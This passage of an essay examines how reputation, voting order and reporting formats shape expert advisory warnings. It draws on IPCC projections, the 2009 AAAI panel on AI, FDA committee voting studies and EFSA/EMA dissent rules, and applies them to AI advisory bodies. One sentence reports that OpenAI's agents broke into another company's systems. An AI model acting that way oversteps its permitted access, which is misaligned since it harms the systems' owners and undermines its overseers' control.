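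Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" rather than exaggerate, as critics of climate science often claim they do. According to the paper, scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for a frightening conclusion than for a reassuring one. A scientist who raises a false alarm also loses more respect among colleagues than one who underestimates a danger.

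To test this, Brysse and colleagues gathered reviews that compared the IPCC's projections with later measurements. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the actual rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than the models predicted. The projections left out greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. But the IPCC's first report projected more warming than occurred, and its statements on hurricanes were close to those of other experts.

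Two cases show how reputation might produce such errors. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large hole could open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The chemistry behind the warning was sound, and in the unusually cold winter of 2010–11 the Arctic lost about as much ozone as the Antarctic does in some years.

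The other case concerns the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose collapse could raise the sea by three to six metres over centuries or longer. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, measurements showed parts of the ice moving faster than the models could reproduce. The panel did not trust the models and had no agreed replacement, so it left possible rapid changes in ice flow out of its projection, which put sea-level rise at 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.

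Several of the report's authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement they could with the evidence available. That may be true, and it is the main weakness of the thesis, because honest caution and fear of embarrassment can lead to the same sentence in a report. The most direct evidence of fear comes from interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the scientists who discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said that authors' best guesses about the climate were often more pessimistic than what they published, and attributed this to the risk of crying wolf. In *Advocacy*, a more recent study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, some said that even a suspicion of bias could damage a career, and that losing the trust of other scientists worried them most.

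The wider record does not support the idea that climate scientists generally understate risks. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, checked models from five decades and found that most had predicted global warming well. The record on sea level is more mixed. The IPCC's 1996 report projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so other errors must have partly offset this one.

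There is also evidence of a tilt towards alarm. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from technical summaries, the IPCC's summaries for policymakers and newspapers. The policy summaries leaned towards the more severe end of the technical findings, and the newspapers leaned further, though both stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepted. This doesn't directly contradict Brysse and colleagues, because the study compares texts with each other, not with the actual climate. Scientists could leave a danger out of the technical chapters, and governments and lead authors could then stress the most severe findings that remained.

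The evidence best fits a narrower claim, that expert assessments tend to leave out dangers nobody can yet model well. The ice sheets were such a danger, as are many of the worst outcomes people fear from AI.

### The 2008–09 panel on AI's long-term future

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel to advise on the long-term effects of AI research. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, all prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell.

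The panel's instructions left ample room for warnings. The panel was to respond to concerns that humans could lose control of intelligent machines, and to consider the "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's idea of machines designing ever more intelligent machines. But the instructions also used the words "myths" and "anxieties" and mentioned films and science fiction.

The members discussed these questions by email and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. Their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. One subgroup proposed telling the public about the "low likelihood" of such outcomes and explaining why scientists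 felt comfortable. The panel also saw value in research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and more study of its likelihood.

The word "overall" suggests that not everyone agreed, but the report doesn't identify who differed or why. It also doesn't give a number for "low", which could mean a one-in-a-million chance, where reassurance would have been reasonable, or a one-in-twenty chance, which would have been an emergency.

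When a book on the subject reprinted Horvitz and Selman's report in 2012, the computer scientist Itamar Arel replied that the report reflected researchers' disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. Arel thought one might come soon, gave deep learning as a promising example, and warned that dismissing human-level AI could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", responded more warmly. He praised the panel's interest in collaboration between people and machines, and thought talk of the singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster.

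According to later slides by Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, panel members felt that the warnings, which had come from outside AI research, were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". About five years later, many researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally learning to see and hear. Selman added that the field had not predicted the success of deep learning, and that many researchers had given up on the neural networks behind it.

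Most of the error therefore looks like an honest mistake in prediction. Reputation may still have contributed, since a researcher who took the warnings seriously would have sided with outsiders and novelists against 24 respected colleagues. Without minutes or private estimates, nobody can say whether any member held back for that reason.

In 2023 at least five of the 25, including both chairs, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Another of the five was David McAllester, who had chaired the panel's group on pace and control. Signing conflicted with the 2009 report's advice to reassure the public. It did not contradict everything in the report, because someone can consider a disaster unlikely and still want to prevent it. The statement also gave people worried about the most severe risks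 allies, in Asch's terms. According to its introduction, voicing such concerns could be difficult, and the statement was meant to show how many experts shared them.

The panel was right to call for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and it foresaw malicious software that learns about its victims. By 2026 an intelligence explosion had not happened, so the panel's scepticism about one was neither proved nor refuted. But control had become a practical problem sooner than the scientists' comfort in 2009 suggested. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and the heads of several leading AI companies had asked for more time to make their products safe.

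### Careers in AI research

Anna and Ben worried only about what observers thought of them. In AI research, the observers often control jobs, computers and money too.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The best-paid jobs have since become very lucrative. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people could expect such sums.

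Companies also own most of the necessary computers. Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the private sector's share of the computing power in their data set rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Because companies also build nearly all the leading models, a university researcher who wants to study them usually needs a company's permission, and sometimes needs the company to donate computing time.

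Public money for AI research is small compared with what large technology companies spend. The US National Science Foundation says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $350 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres. The figures aren't directly comparable, because data centres mostly serve customers, but they suggest where a researcher would look for resources.

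A professor with no financial ties to AI companies may still hope to work at one later or place students there. On an advisory body staffed by AI developers, people from that company may be in the room, so the professor would know that the company will hear any criticism.

There is little direct evidence that concerns about reputation and careers silence AI researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' terms of use deter independent safety tests because researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or sue. This applies more to testing than to advice, but an adviser who relies on such an account has the same reason to be careful.

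Success can also make people less dependent on future employers. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, was 75 and hardly needed another job. At the Federal Reserve, the newer members changed most, and a young researcher on an AI body may likewise have more to fear than a famous one. But skilled engineers are scarce, and one who offends a company can often find work at a competitor. The risk is greatest when the criticism applies to the whole industry, since every employer may resent it.

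### What people can gain by warning

Warnings can also help a career. Newspapers and broadcasters are more likely to interview a scientist who predicts a catastrophe than one who expects moderate trouble. Brysse and colleagues note that climate sceptics have long alleged that researchers exaggerate to win attention and funding. The projections that Brysse and colleagues examined did not fit this allegation, but researchers do have an incentive to exaggerate.

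In AI, grants from donors who fear a catastrophe create a similar incentive. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical research on AI safety. That is tiny compared with the industry's spending, but large for a small institute. Warnings can also bring political influence, because a government setting up a body on AI risk tends to look for people known for their work on it.

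Concern for reputation can also push a group towards alarm. In the model, Ben copies Anna whichever answer she gives. If most members of a panel believe that AI may cause a catastrophe, a member who finds the evidence weak may keep quiet or agree to avoid standing alone. A unanimous warning from such a panel is no more reliable than unanimous reassurance from a panel of optimists.

Companies can profit from calling their technology dangerous because this also implies that it is powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive text. The decision drew wide press coverage, and critics called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The episode is consistent with either hype or real caution.

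Warnings of danger can also help justify rules that favor large companies. A $10 million testing requirement is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but could ruin a start-up. When the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, some critics suspected that they wanted such rules or were trying to distract from harm their products were already causing.

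Self-interest could explain why a particular company warns about AI, but it hardly explains why people with very different interests do too. Many of the people who signed the statement were professors with no AI product to sell. A warning can also hurt the company that gives it. Regulators, and lawyers in later lawsuits, can quote a chief executive who calls the company's own technology a threat to humanity, and customers might prefer a supplier that sounds less worried.

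### Telling sincere warnings from strategic ones

The most useful evidence of whether a warning is sincere is what the person gives up to make it. Suppose a recipient thinks an engineer's warning is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. If 40% of sincere engineers would give up valuable shares to make such a warning, but only 5% of strategic ones would, then seeing the engineer give up shares multiplies the odds of sincerity by eight and raises the probability from 50% to about 89%. If the warning is also likely to make the engineer famous, more of the strategic engineers will give up their shares. If 20% of them would do so instead of 5%, the probability rises only to about 67%.

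A developer loses nothing by warning of a risk when it proposes a limit on all models larger than its own. Its warning is more credible if it delays its own product or supports a rule that would cost it more than its competitors.

Private records can also help show whether a warning is sincere. If an executive warns legislators of a catastrophe but tells investors that the product is well under control, at least one audience is getting a slanted account. If the executive had emailed the same worry to colleagues who had nothing to offer in return, before the subject attracted publicity, that would be good evidence of sincerity. People who receive a warning seldom see such emails unless a court or an investigation makes them public.

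A sincere person should also be willing to say what would prove the warning wrong. That requires a testable claim, such as "This model will help an amateur make a pathogen", rather than "AI threatens civilisation". If tests find nothing and the person lowers their estimate of the risk, that suggests sincerity. Someone who repeats the warning unchanged each time tests find nothing may be strategic, but may also be sincere and stubborn.

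An advisory body could measure how reputation affects the risk estimates its members give. A secretary could collect anonymous estimates before a discussion and signed ones afterward. If five of 13 members anonymously put the chance of a serious accident above 10%, but only one signs such an estimate, the others may be hiding their concern. If the reverse happens, some may be exaggerating for an audience. The discussion could also have changed members' minds, so the secretary would need to collect anonymous estimates again alongside the signed ones. In a group this small, members would also have to trust that nobody could guess who wrote each estimate.

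Researchers could look for the same effects across many people by comparing what they say about risk before and after they join or leave an AI company, or gain or lose a grant. If people give higher risk estimates soon after leaving a company, their jobs may have kept them from speaking openly. But some people leave because they have become more worried, so the timing alone would not prove this.

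A sincere warning can be wrong, and a company that exaggerates a danger to hurt a competitor may still have found a real fault. If outsiders can repeat the test behind a warning, the advisory body should have them do so and need not spend much time on motives. Motives matter most when only the person or company giving the warning has seen the evidence, as is often true of warnings from inside an AI company.

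## How speaking and voting order change the amount of dissent

Even members with no reputation to protect may vote against their own evidence if they hear other votes first. They may reasonably think that several colleagues are more likely to be right than they are. But if everyone reasons this way, a long series of matching votes may reflect the evidence of only two or three people.

### How two votes can hide a warning

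Suppose 13 council members vote in turn on whether an AI system is safe. Each has studied the system alone, with a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. Before the studies, safe and unsafe were equally likely. The members care only about being right and hear the earlier votes but not the reasons.

Clara votes first and says "safe", so everyone knows what her study found. David also says "safe". If his study had pointed to danger, it would have cancelled out Clara's and left him undecided. We assume an undecided member follows their own study, so he would not have said "safe". Everyone therefore knows his finding too.

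Emma's study suggests that the system is unsafe. She now knows of two studies that point to safety and one that points to danger. The chance of that combination is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if the system is safe and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if it is unsafe. The chance that it is safe is therefore 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063), or 70%, so Emma votes "safe" and her vote does not reflect her own study's warning.

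Emma would have voted "safe" whatever she had found, so the next member learns nothing from her vote. That member is in the same position as Emma and also votes "safe" whatever they find, as does everyone after. Economists call this an information cascade. If the system is unsafe, about eight of the last 11 members will have found evidence of danger, but the council will still vote 13–0 that it is safe.

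If the system is unsafe, the first two voters both get it wrong 9% of the time and both get it right 49% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, and the next two voters are in the same position as the first two. Over 13 votes, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. If all 13 voted at once, each relying on their own study, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. Two mistaken warnings can also start a cascade in which everyone else condemns a safe system.

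Emma could have prevented the cascade by saying that her own study pointed to danger but that she was deferring to her colleagues. It would also have helped to ask members whether to delay the release, rather than whether it was safe. Emma still saw a 30% chance of danger when she voted "safe", far above the 2% at which delay was worthwhile in the earlier example, so she would have voted to delay.

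*Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (2020) notes that herding is a particular risk when the most able members vote first, since the others have more reason to copy them. But it points out that later voters have more information, and cites research on online recommendations in which sequential voting promoted better content than independent voting did.

### The FDA's switch in 2007

Until mid-2007, FDA committee members voted aloud, one after another, and could explain their votes as they cast them. Some disliked going first. When the vote on Vioxx began in 1999, the first member called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

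Some committee members have followed the votes they heard before their own. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes a 2003 vote on whether a committee could dismiss a safety concern about Ariflo, a lung drug. One member thought that everyone should answer no, with caveats, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". The vote was 12–0, and only the transcript shows that one of the 12 disagreed.

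All the FDA's advisory committees switched to simultaneous voting around the start of August 2007. At first members voted by raising their hands, and later by pressing buttons. Once the chair has announced the count, each member states their vote for the record and may explain it. The FDA said it wanted to avoid "momentum", in which early votes influence later ones, perhaps without the later voters noticing.

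The agency rejected secret ballots because it wanted the public to know each expert's opinion. Urfalino and Costa add an argument from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who distinguished two kinds of interest. Secrecy lets a doctor vote freely if they fear that a company will stop offering research contracts. But a doctor who owns the company's shares gains from approval whether or not the vote is secret, so secrecy only hides a possible bias. On an AI advisory body, a secret ballot would therefore help a professor who hopes for a job in industry, but it would also shield a founder from scrutiny. A unanimous result would still reveal how everyone voted.

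### How many members followed earlier votes

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) compared 10,466 votes on 813 questions from before and after the switch from sequential to simultaneous voting. Members were unanimous on 48% of questions before the switch and 29% after it.

The later drugs might have been harder to judge, so that difference does not prove herding. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model in which, as in the example of Clara, David and Emma, each member has private evidence and some also take earlier votes into account. Nobody could copy anyone else in the simultaneous votes, so these help the researchers estimate how reliable the members' evidence is and how cautious the members are. The researchers then use the exact order of yes and no votes in the earlier meetings to estimate how far members followed one another.

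According to the model, about half the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9% of sequential votes actually went against the member's own assessment, because members who are willing to follow usually agree with the earlier voters anyway. On a panel of 13, that is roughly one vote per question. Even so, in simulations where yes and no started out equally likely, panels were unanimous 25% of the time when members voted in turn and 9% of the time when they voted at the same time.

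Temporary members were more willing to follow earlier voters than regular members were (55% compared with 38%), and patient representatives were the least willing, at 32%. Members with a conflict-of-interest waiver also seemed more prone to herding. First-time members were more likely than others to vote with the majority of those who had already voted, which could be a problem for a new AI council, where every member is new.

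The model's main weakness is that it assumes members react only to votes, when they often heard reasons as well. A member who changes their mind after a good argument has learned something. Urfalino and Costa found 15 cases in which members openly switched their votes, and most seem to have followed a colleague's comment or renewed discussion. But the transcript would not show whether a member had silently given up an objection before their turn.

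Newham and Midjord also estimated that simultaneous voting gives the right answer more often than sequential voting, and that its advantage is largest when members' evidence is unreliable. Evidence about new AI systems is often weaker than evidence from a clinical trial, so an AI advisory body may gain more from simultaneous voting than a drug committee does.

### How the voting rule changed the discussion

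Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou think the voting rule mattered mainly through its effect on the discussion before the vote. Members who must all vote at once can't wait to hear the other votes, as members voting in turn can, so they have to find out what their colleagues know during the discussion. Chan and Markou tested this idea on 1,091 votes from 563 FDA meetings between 1999 and 2016 in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, published in *Management Science*.

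In the raw data, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the switch. Some of that drop could reflect differences in the products, questions or committee members. After adjusting for these, Chan and Markou estimated a drop from about 45% to 32%.

The researchers measured how broad each discussion was with software that represents words as points in space, with words of similar meaning close together. A meeting that moves from trial design to side effects to patients' habits produces a larger cloud of points than one that stays on one subject. By this measure, discussions became broader after the switch. Members also shared the speaking time more equally, and the proportion of their questions addressed to a fellow member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%.

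Broader discussion accounted for about half (52.5%) of the drop in unanimity. The rest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but herding could still explain some or all of it. The estimate for discussion is also uncertain, because a drug that is hard to judge may cause both a wide-ranging discussion and a split vote, and the researchers could adjust only for the kinds of difficulty they could measure.

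The two explanations have different practical consequences. If members copy earlier votes, a secretary can solve the problem by collecting the votes at once. If the rule works by making members question one another, members need to know at the start of the meeting how the vote will be taken. A body that never votes and only negotiates a text would get neither benefit.

Chan and Markou also found that discussions were broader when members' total financial conflicts of interest were larger. They suggest that the FDA accepts such members because they have rare knowledge. This supports the case for including developers on advisory bodies. However, the study measured the range of subjects discussed, not whether members were candid about them. A developer who raised new subjects to distract from a failed test would make the discussion look broader. People without industry knowledge can also broaden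 discussion. Committees with more varied professions had broader discussions, as did those with a larger share of consumer representatives, though the evidence on consumer representatives was weaker.

### Did the advice improve?

More disagreement is useful only if it leads to better advice. Chan and Markou therefore followed 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted how many later left the market because of safety or effectiveness problems, and how many received a new or stronger boxed warning, the most serious warning on a drug's label.

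| What happened after approval | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Drug withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning added | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees did not achieve this by rejecting more drugs. They recommended 67% of new drugs before the switch and 72% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

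But there were only 11 withdrawals. If the switch had made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in ten, by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. The older drugs had also been on sale for longer, so problems had had more time to appear. When Chan and Markou adjusted for that, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically clear. They could not count the opposite mistake, rejecting a good drug, because rejected drugs rarely reach the market.

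Another weakness of the study's before-and-after design is that every committee switched at the same time, so there was no control group that kept the old rule. Anything else that changed around 2007 could have caused the improvement. Congress limited conflict-of-interest waivers that year, and the Vioxx scandal may have made both members and FDA staff more alert to risk. The findings about voting and discussion held up when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the switch, and when they compared meetings with the same chair. These checks make a slow trend or a change of chairs less likely explanations, but they can't rule out another sudden change in the same year.

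Other research suggests that a new voting rule may not help much. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) used FDA transcripts to model how committee members learn from one another. It found that discussion made the committees considerably more accurate, but that changing the discussion rules or the membership did not always help. A body that cut discussion short to keep its members independent could easily become less accurate.

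Sequential voting can still lead to good choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, studied 198,275 votes in elections for Wikipedia's administrators, where editors vote in public over about a week and give short reasons. Later voters offered less evidence and more often wrote phrases like "per above". They seemed to respond to how much others had already written, not to the size of the majority. The margin of victory overstated how closely voters had examined the candidate, but administrators chosen in elections with many "per above" votes performed no worse afterwards.

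That result is only partly reassuring for a body that looks for dangers. A Wikipedia candidate has a long public record that early voters can check. If only one member of an AI council has seen a worrying test result, the early voters may not know there is anything to check.

### What spoken votes concealed

The 2007 switch also ended spoken votes, and Urfalino and Costa consider this at least as important as the end of voting in turn. A member who votes aloud can add a condition, but it does not appear in the count.

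In 2005, a panel on painkillers voted 17 to 15 to back the return of Vioxx, and members with industry ties helped swing the result. Critics looked closely at the members' finances but missed that four of the 17 had said something like "yes, but only for children" or "yes, with restrictions". The question was about general sale, so these four had not really agreed to it. Without them, the count would have been 13 for and 15 against.

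Members who vote by pressing a button must choose yes, no or abstain, and cannot express a condition. Abstentions rose from 4 of 737 votes shortly before the switch to buttons to 51 of 1,236 after it. Perhaps some members who would once have said a hesitant yes now abstained. The count would then show their doubts, but readers would need the transcript to learn the reasons.

If members of an AI advisory body think a model is safe for office work but not for controlling laboratory equipment, a single question about whether it is safe will hide their warning, whichever way they vote. The body could avoid this by asking about each use separately.

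### Who speaks first

Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of those who speak first in the discussion. Broniatowski and colleagues, in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, examined split votes on an FDA panel for heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Members' seats determined when they spoke, and those who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted sequentially or simultaneously.

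A simple cascade would produce the opposite pattern, because late voters would join the majority. Early speakers may instead define the problem and win over undecided colleagues. A late speaker who disagrees would then have fewer people left to persuade, since many have already committed themselves in public, and the dissent would persist as a minority view.

The study did not test that explanation, and seats were not assigned at random. According to Newham and Midjord, the chair and the committee's executive secretary agreed on the seating plan. A chair who expected a member to disagree could have put that person at the end. Newham and Midjord found no link between the order and members' education or regular status, but the order could still be linked to members' opinions. The evidence from meetings with simultaneous voting is also fairly weak (p = 0.045) and comes from one panel.

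The study also shows that this panel held some simultaneous votes before 2007. If other committees did too, the before-and-after comparison understates the effect of the new rule.

Changing the speaking order takes almost no effort. A chair can rotate the order from one question to the next and speak last. On a council with both chief executives and academics, the chair could ask the academics first, before they hear what the most powerful people in the room think.

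### Appointed and sincere dissenters

If nobody objects, a chair can ask a member to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants considered how much compensation to award. Each participant favoured a low sum and learned that two others agreed. A fourth person, B, either agreed or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed B meant it, while others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

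The experimenters wrote B's arguments in advance and used the same ones in both versions. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more support for the view they already held, whereas the sincere dissenter led them to consider the case from more sides.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with several versions of a devil's advocate, measuring the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. In some versions the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion, and in one it did not. The sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, and that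 they cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending.

A devil's advocate can still be better than no critic. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions after a devil's advocate had criticised a plan than after they had received only an expert's recommendation. This is compatible with Nemeth's findings, because Nemeth compared devil's advocates with sincere opponents rather than with no opposition.

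A member who has a real doubt but fears for their reputation could also volunteer to be devil's advocate, which may protect them by letting them make the argument without presenting it as their own. But colleagues may then treat a sincere warning as a performance. The body may also cite the exercise as evidence that it considered the other side, when nobody in the room believed that side's case. An AI body would do better to invite a researcher who holds the opposing view, and to use a devil's advocate only when it can't find one.

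### What outsiders can see of AI bodies

All the FDA studies relied on public votes and transcripts. None of the current AI bodies described above, including PCAST, the UN panel, the experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* and OpenAI's council, appears to publish individual votes or full meeting transcripts. The closest equivalent was probably the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 2020 and whose members included employees of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. It discussed and voted on recommendations at public meetings that people could watch online. But a study like Newham and Midjord's would need hundreds of recorded votes, including many split ones, and no AI body has produced anything close to that.

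Without such records, outsiders cannot tell how much evidence a unanimous report contains, because it reads the same whether members answered independently or followed one another. Suppose a 13-member council unanimously announces that a system is safe, and each member's own study had a 70% chance of being right, as in Emma's case. If the members answered independently, the odds that the system is safe are about 60,000 to 1. If they answered in turn and the last 11 followed the first two, the chance that it is safe is only about 84%.

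Outsiders also cannot find out who spoke first, whether anyone changed position during the meeting, or whether anyone supported a member who had a warning. A body may have good reasons to keep its discussions private, such as protecting companies' secrets or details that could help an attacker. But it could report, without revealing any secrets, whether members wrote down their answers before hearing anyone else's and how many gave each answer. Readers could then tell whether 13 matching opinions came from 13 separate judgements.

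## How dissent is written down or left out

Recipients of an advisory body's report rarely attend its meetings, so a warning that members argued over for hours may reach a minister as one cautious sentence, or not at all. Bodies report disagreement in four main ways: a single consensus text, a range of views, a vote count, and a minority opinion, which is a signed statement of disagreement published with the report.

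### Four reports of the same disagreement

Suppose a 13-member council advises on whether to release an AI system. Eleven members put the chance of a serious accident at 0.5%. The other two put it at 20% because they trust a worrying test result that the rest consider a fluke.

| Form | What the report might print | What the recipient cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus text | "A serious accident is unlikely." | That anyone disagreed |
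| Range of views | "Estimates ran from 0.5% to 20%." | How many members gave each estimate, and why |
| Vote count | "Eleven for release, two against." | How much danger the two see, and why |
| Minority opinion | Two signed pages on the test result | Whether any of the other 11 have doubts |

All 13 members could honestly sign the consensus text, because an accident with a 20% chance is still unlikely. But in the earlier example, delay was worthwhile if the chance of an accident was above 2%, so the text covers both a system the company should release and one it should delay.

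The recipient must decide how much to trust the two dissenters. If there is an 8% chance that their estimate is right, the overall chance of an accident is 0.08 × 20% + 0.92 × 0.5%, or about 2.1%, and the company should wait. Whether their estimate is that likely to be right depends on the test result, which only the minority opinion describes.

A vote count is more useful when the vote is close. In 2018 an FDA committee backed the drug volanesorsen by 12 votes to 8, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. A split like that gives an official reason to look further, but they still need the transcript to learn what worried the eight who voted against it.

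Some bodies count votes but publish only the statements that pass a threshold. *Making useful clinical guidelines* describes a method for writing medical guidelines in which a group can recommend a statement only if 80% of its members agree with it. Members vote anonymously and may reword a failed statement and vote again, for up to three rounds. On a council of 13, a statement would need 11 votes, so a warning that 10 members supported would fail. The group may still mention it in the guideline's discussion section, where a busy reader is less likely to see it.

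A body can also combine the forms. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary of disputed scientific terms, gives each definition with its contributors' average agreement and confidence. Contributors who still disagreed could add a dissent, which the glossary printed unedited. Dissenters could remain anonymous, but all of them signed, which is easier in a dispute over definitions than in one that could cost a company billions.

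### Minority opinions at the European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food for the European Union. The law that created it, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), lets its scientific panels decide by majority but requires them to record minority opinions.

EFSA's *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2020) turned that sentence into a procedure. Any panel member may write a minority opinion. The member must present it by the meeting at which the panel votes, give arguments, identify the disputed part of the text, and sign it. The panel must then discuss it, and the minutes record any comments. EFSA prints the minority opinion inside the panel's own opinion.

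These conditions discourage unsupported objections, since a member who merely dislikes a conclusion has to find an argument against it. The deadline also gives dissenters a chance to persuade their colleagues before the vote.

Other views that members express during the panel's deliberations stay confidential. This protects a member who raises a doubt and later drops it. But a member who still has the doubt must either sign it or leave it out, and the 2020 rules include no specific protection against retaliation.

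EFSA's rules also require the chairs of working groups, which prepare drafts, to report diverging views to the panel, and the published minutes list any that concern the final draft. PCAST's founding order has no such rule for its subcommittees.

In 2010 an EFSA panel kept the safe daily intake of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and can linings, at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. One member, Catherine Leclercq, dissented. She wrote that recent studies raised uncertainties that this limit might not cover, and that EFSA should call it temporary. She agreed that the studies were too weak to justify a new limit.

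EFSA cut the limit to 4 micrograms in 2015 and labelled it temporary, so Leclercq's caution became the agency's position within five years. In 2023 it cut the limit again, to 0.0002 micrograms, which is 250,000 times lower than in 2010. However, the later panels relied partly on newer evidence, and Germany's risk assessment institute and the European Medicines Agency both disputed the 2023 figure.

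### Divergent positions at the European Medicines Agency

A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises the European Commission on whether to allow a medicine on the market. Under EMA's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024), members seek consensus and vote if they cannot reach it. Members who disagree must give their reasons in writing. EMA names the dissenting members in the committee's opinion, appends their statements and publishes their reasons.

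The voting rule gives objectors some power too. A recommendation to approve needs the support of more than half of all members entitled to vote, including those absent. The committee has one member from each of the 27 EU countries and up to five additional experts, so approval can require 17 votes out of 32. If only the minimum of 22 members take part, six objectors can block approval. A tie counts as a negative opinion.

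Members from Norway and other non-EU countries in the European Economic Area have no vote, but EMA still states their positions separately and appends their reasons if they disagree. An AI body could likewise deny developers a vote but publish their signed positions.

Unlike EFSA's rules, the article on divergent positions does not require the majority to discuss or answer them. The dissenters' main protection is a rule that bars their own governments from giving members instructions that conflict with the members' duties.

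EMA does not make it easy to find out how often members dissent. Its *Key figures in 2025* counts 104 medicines recommended and seven given negative opinions, but not how many of these opinions carried a divergent position. A researcher could count the divergent positions by opening each opinion, but could not do so for a body whose reports leave dissent out.

### Dissent in US National Academies reports

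The US National Academies put more weight on agreement. According to their *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), consensus reports represent "the position of the National Academies" and not only the views of the committee that wrote them. Independent experts review each draft. The drafts and reviews stay confidential even after publication, according to the Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether an early draft contained a stronger warning.

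A committee member who cannot accept the text may add a dissent, which usually appears at the back of the report. In 1980 a committee on low doses of radiation published a report with two dissents. Its members disagreed about how to use data on atomic bomb survivors to estimate the cancer risk of small doses. The majority took a middle position. Edward Radford, the committee's chair, wrote that the committee's risk estimates were too low, and the physicist Harald Rossi wrote that they were too high.

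Ten years later, after scientists had recalculated the survivors' doses and followed them for longer, a new committee estimated the risk to be three to four times higher than the 1980 report had. Radford had been closer to the truth. Readers in 1980 could not have known that, but they could see that the experts disagreed about the method and could read each side's reasons for its choice.

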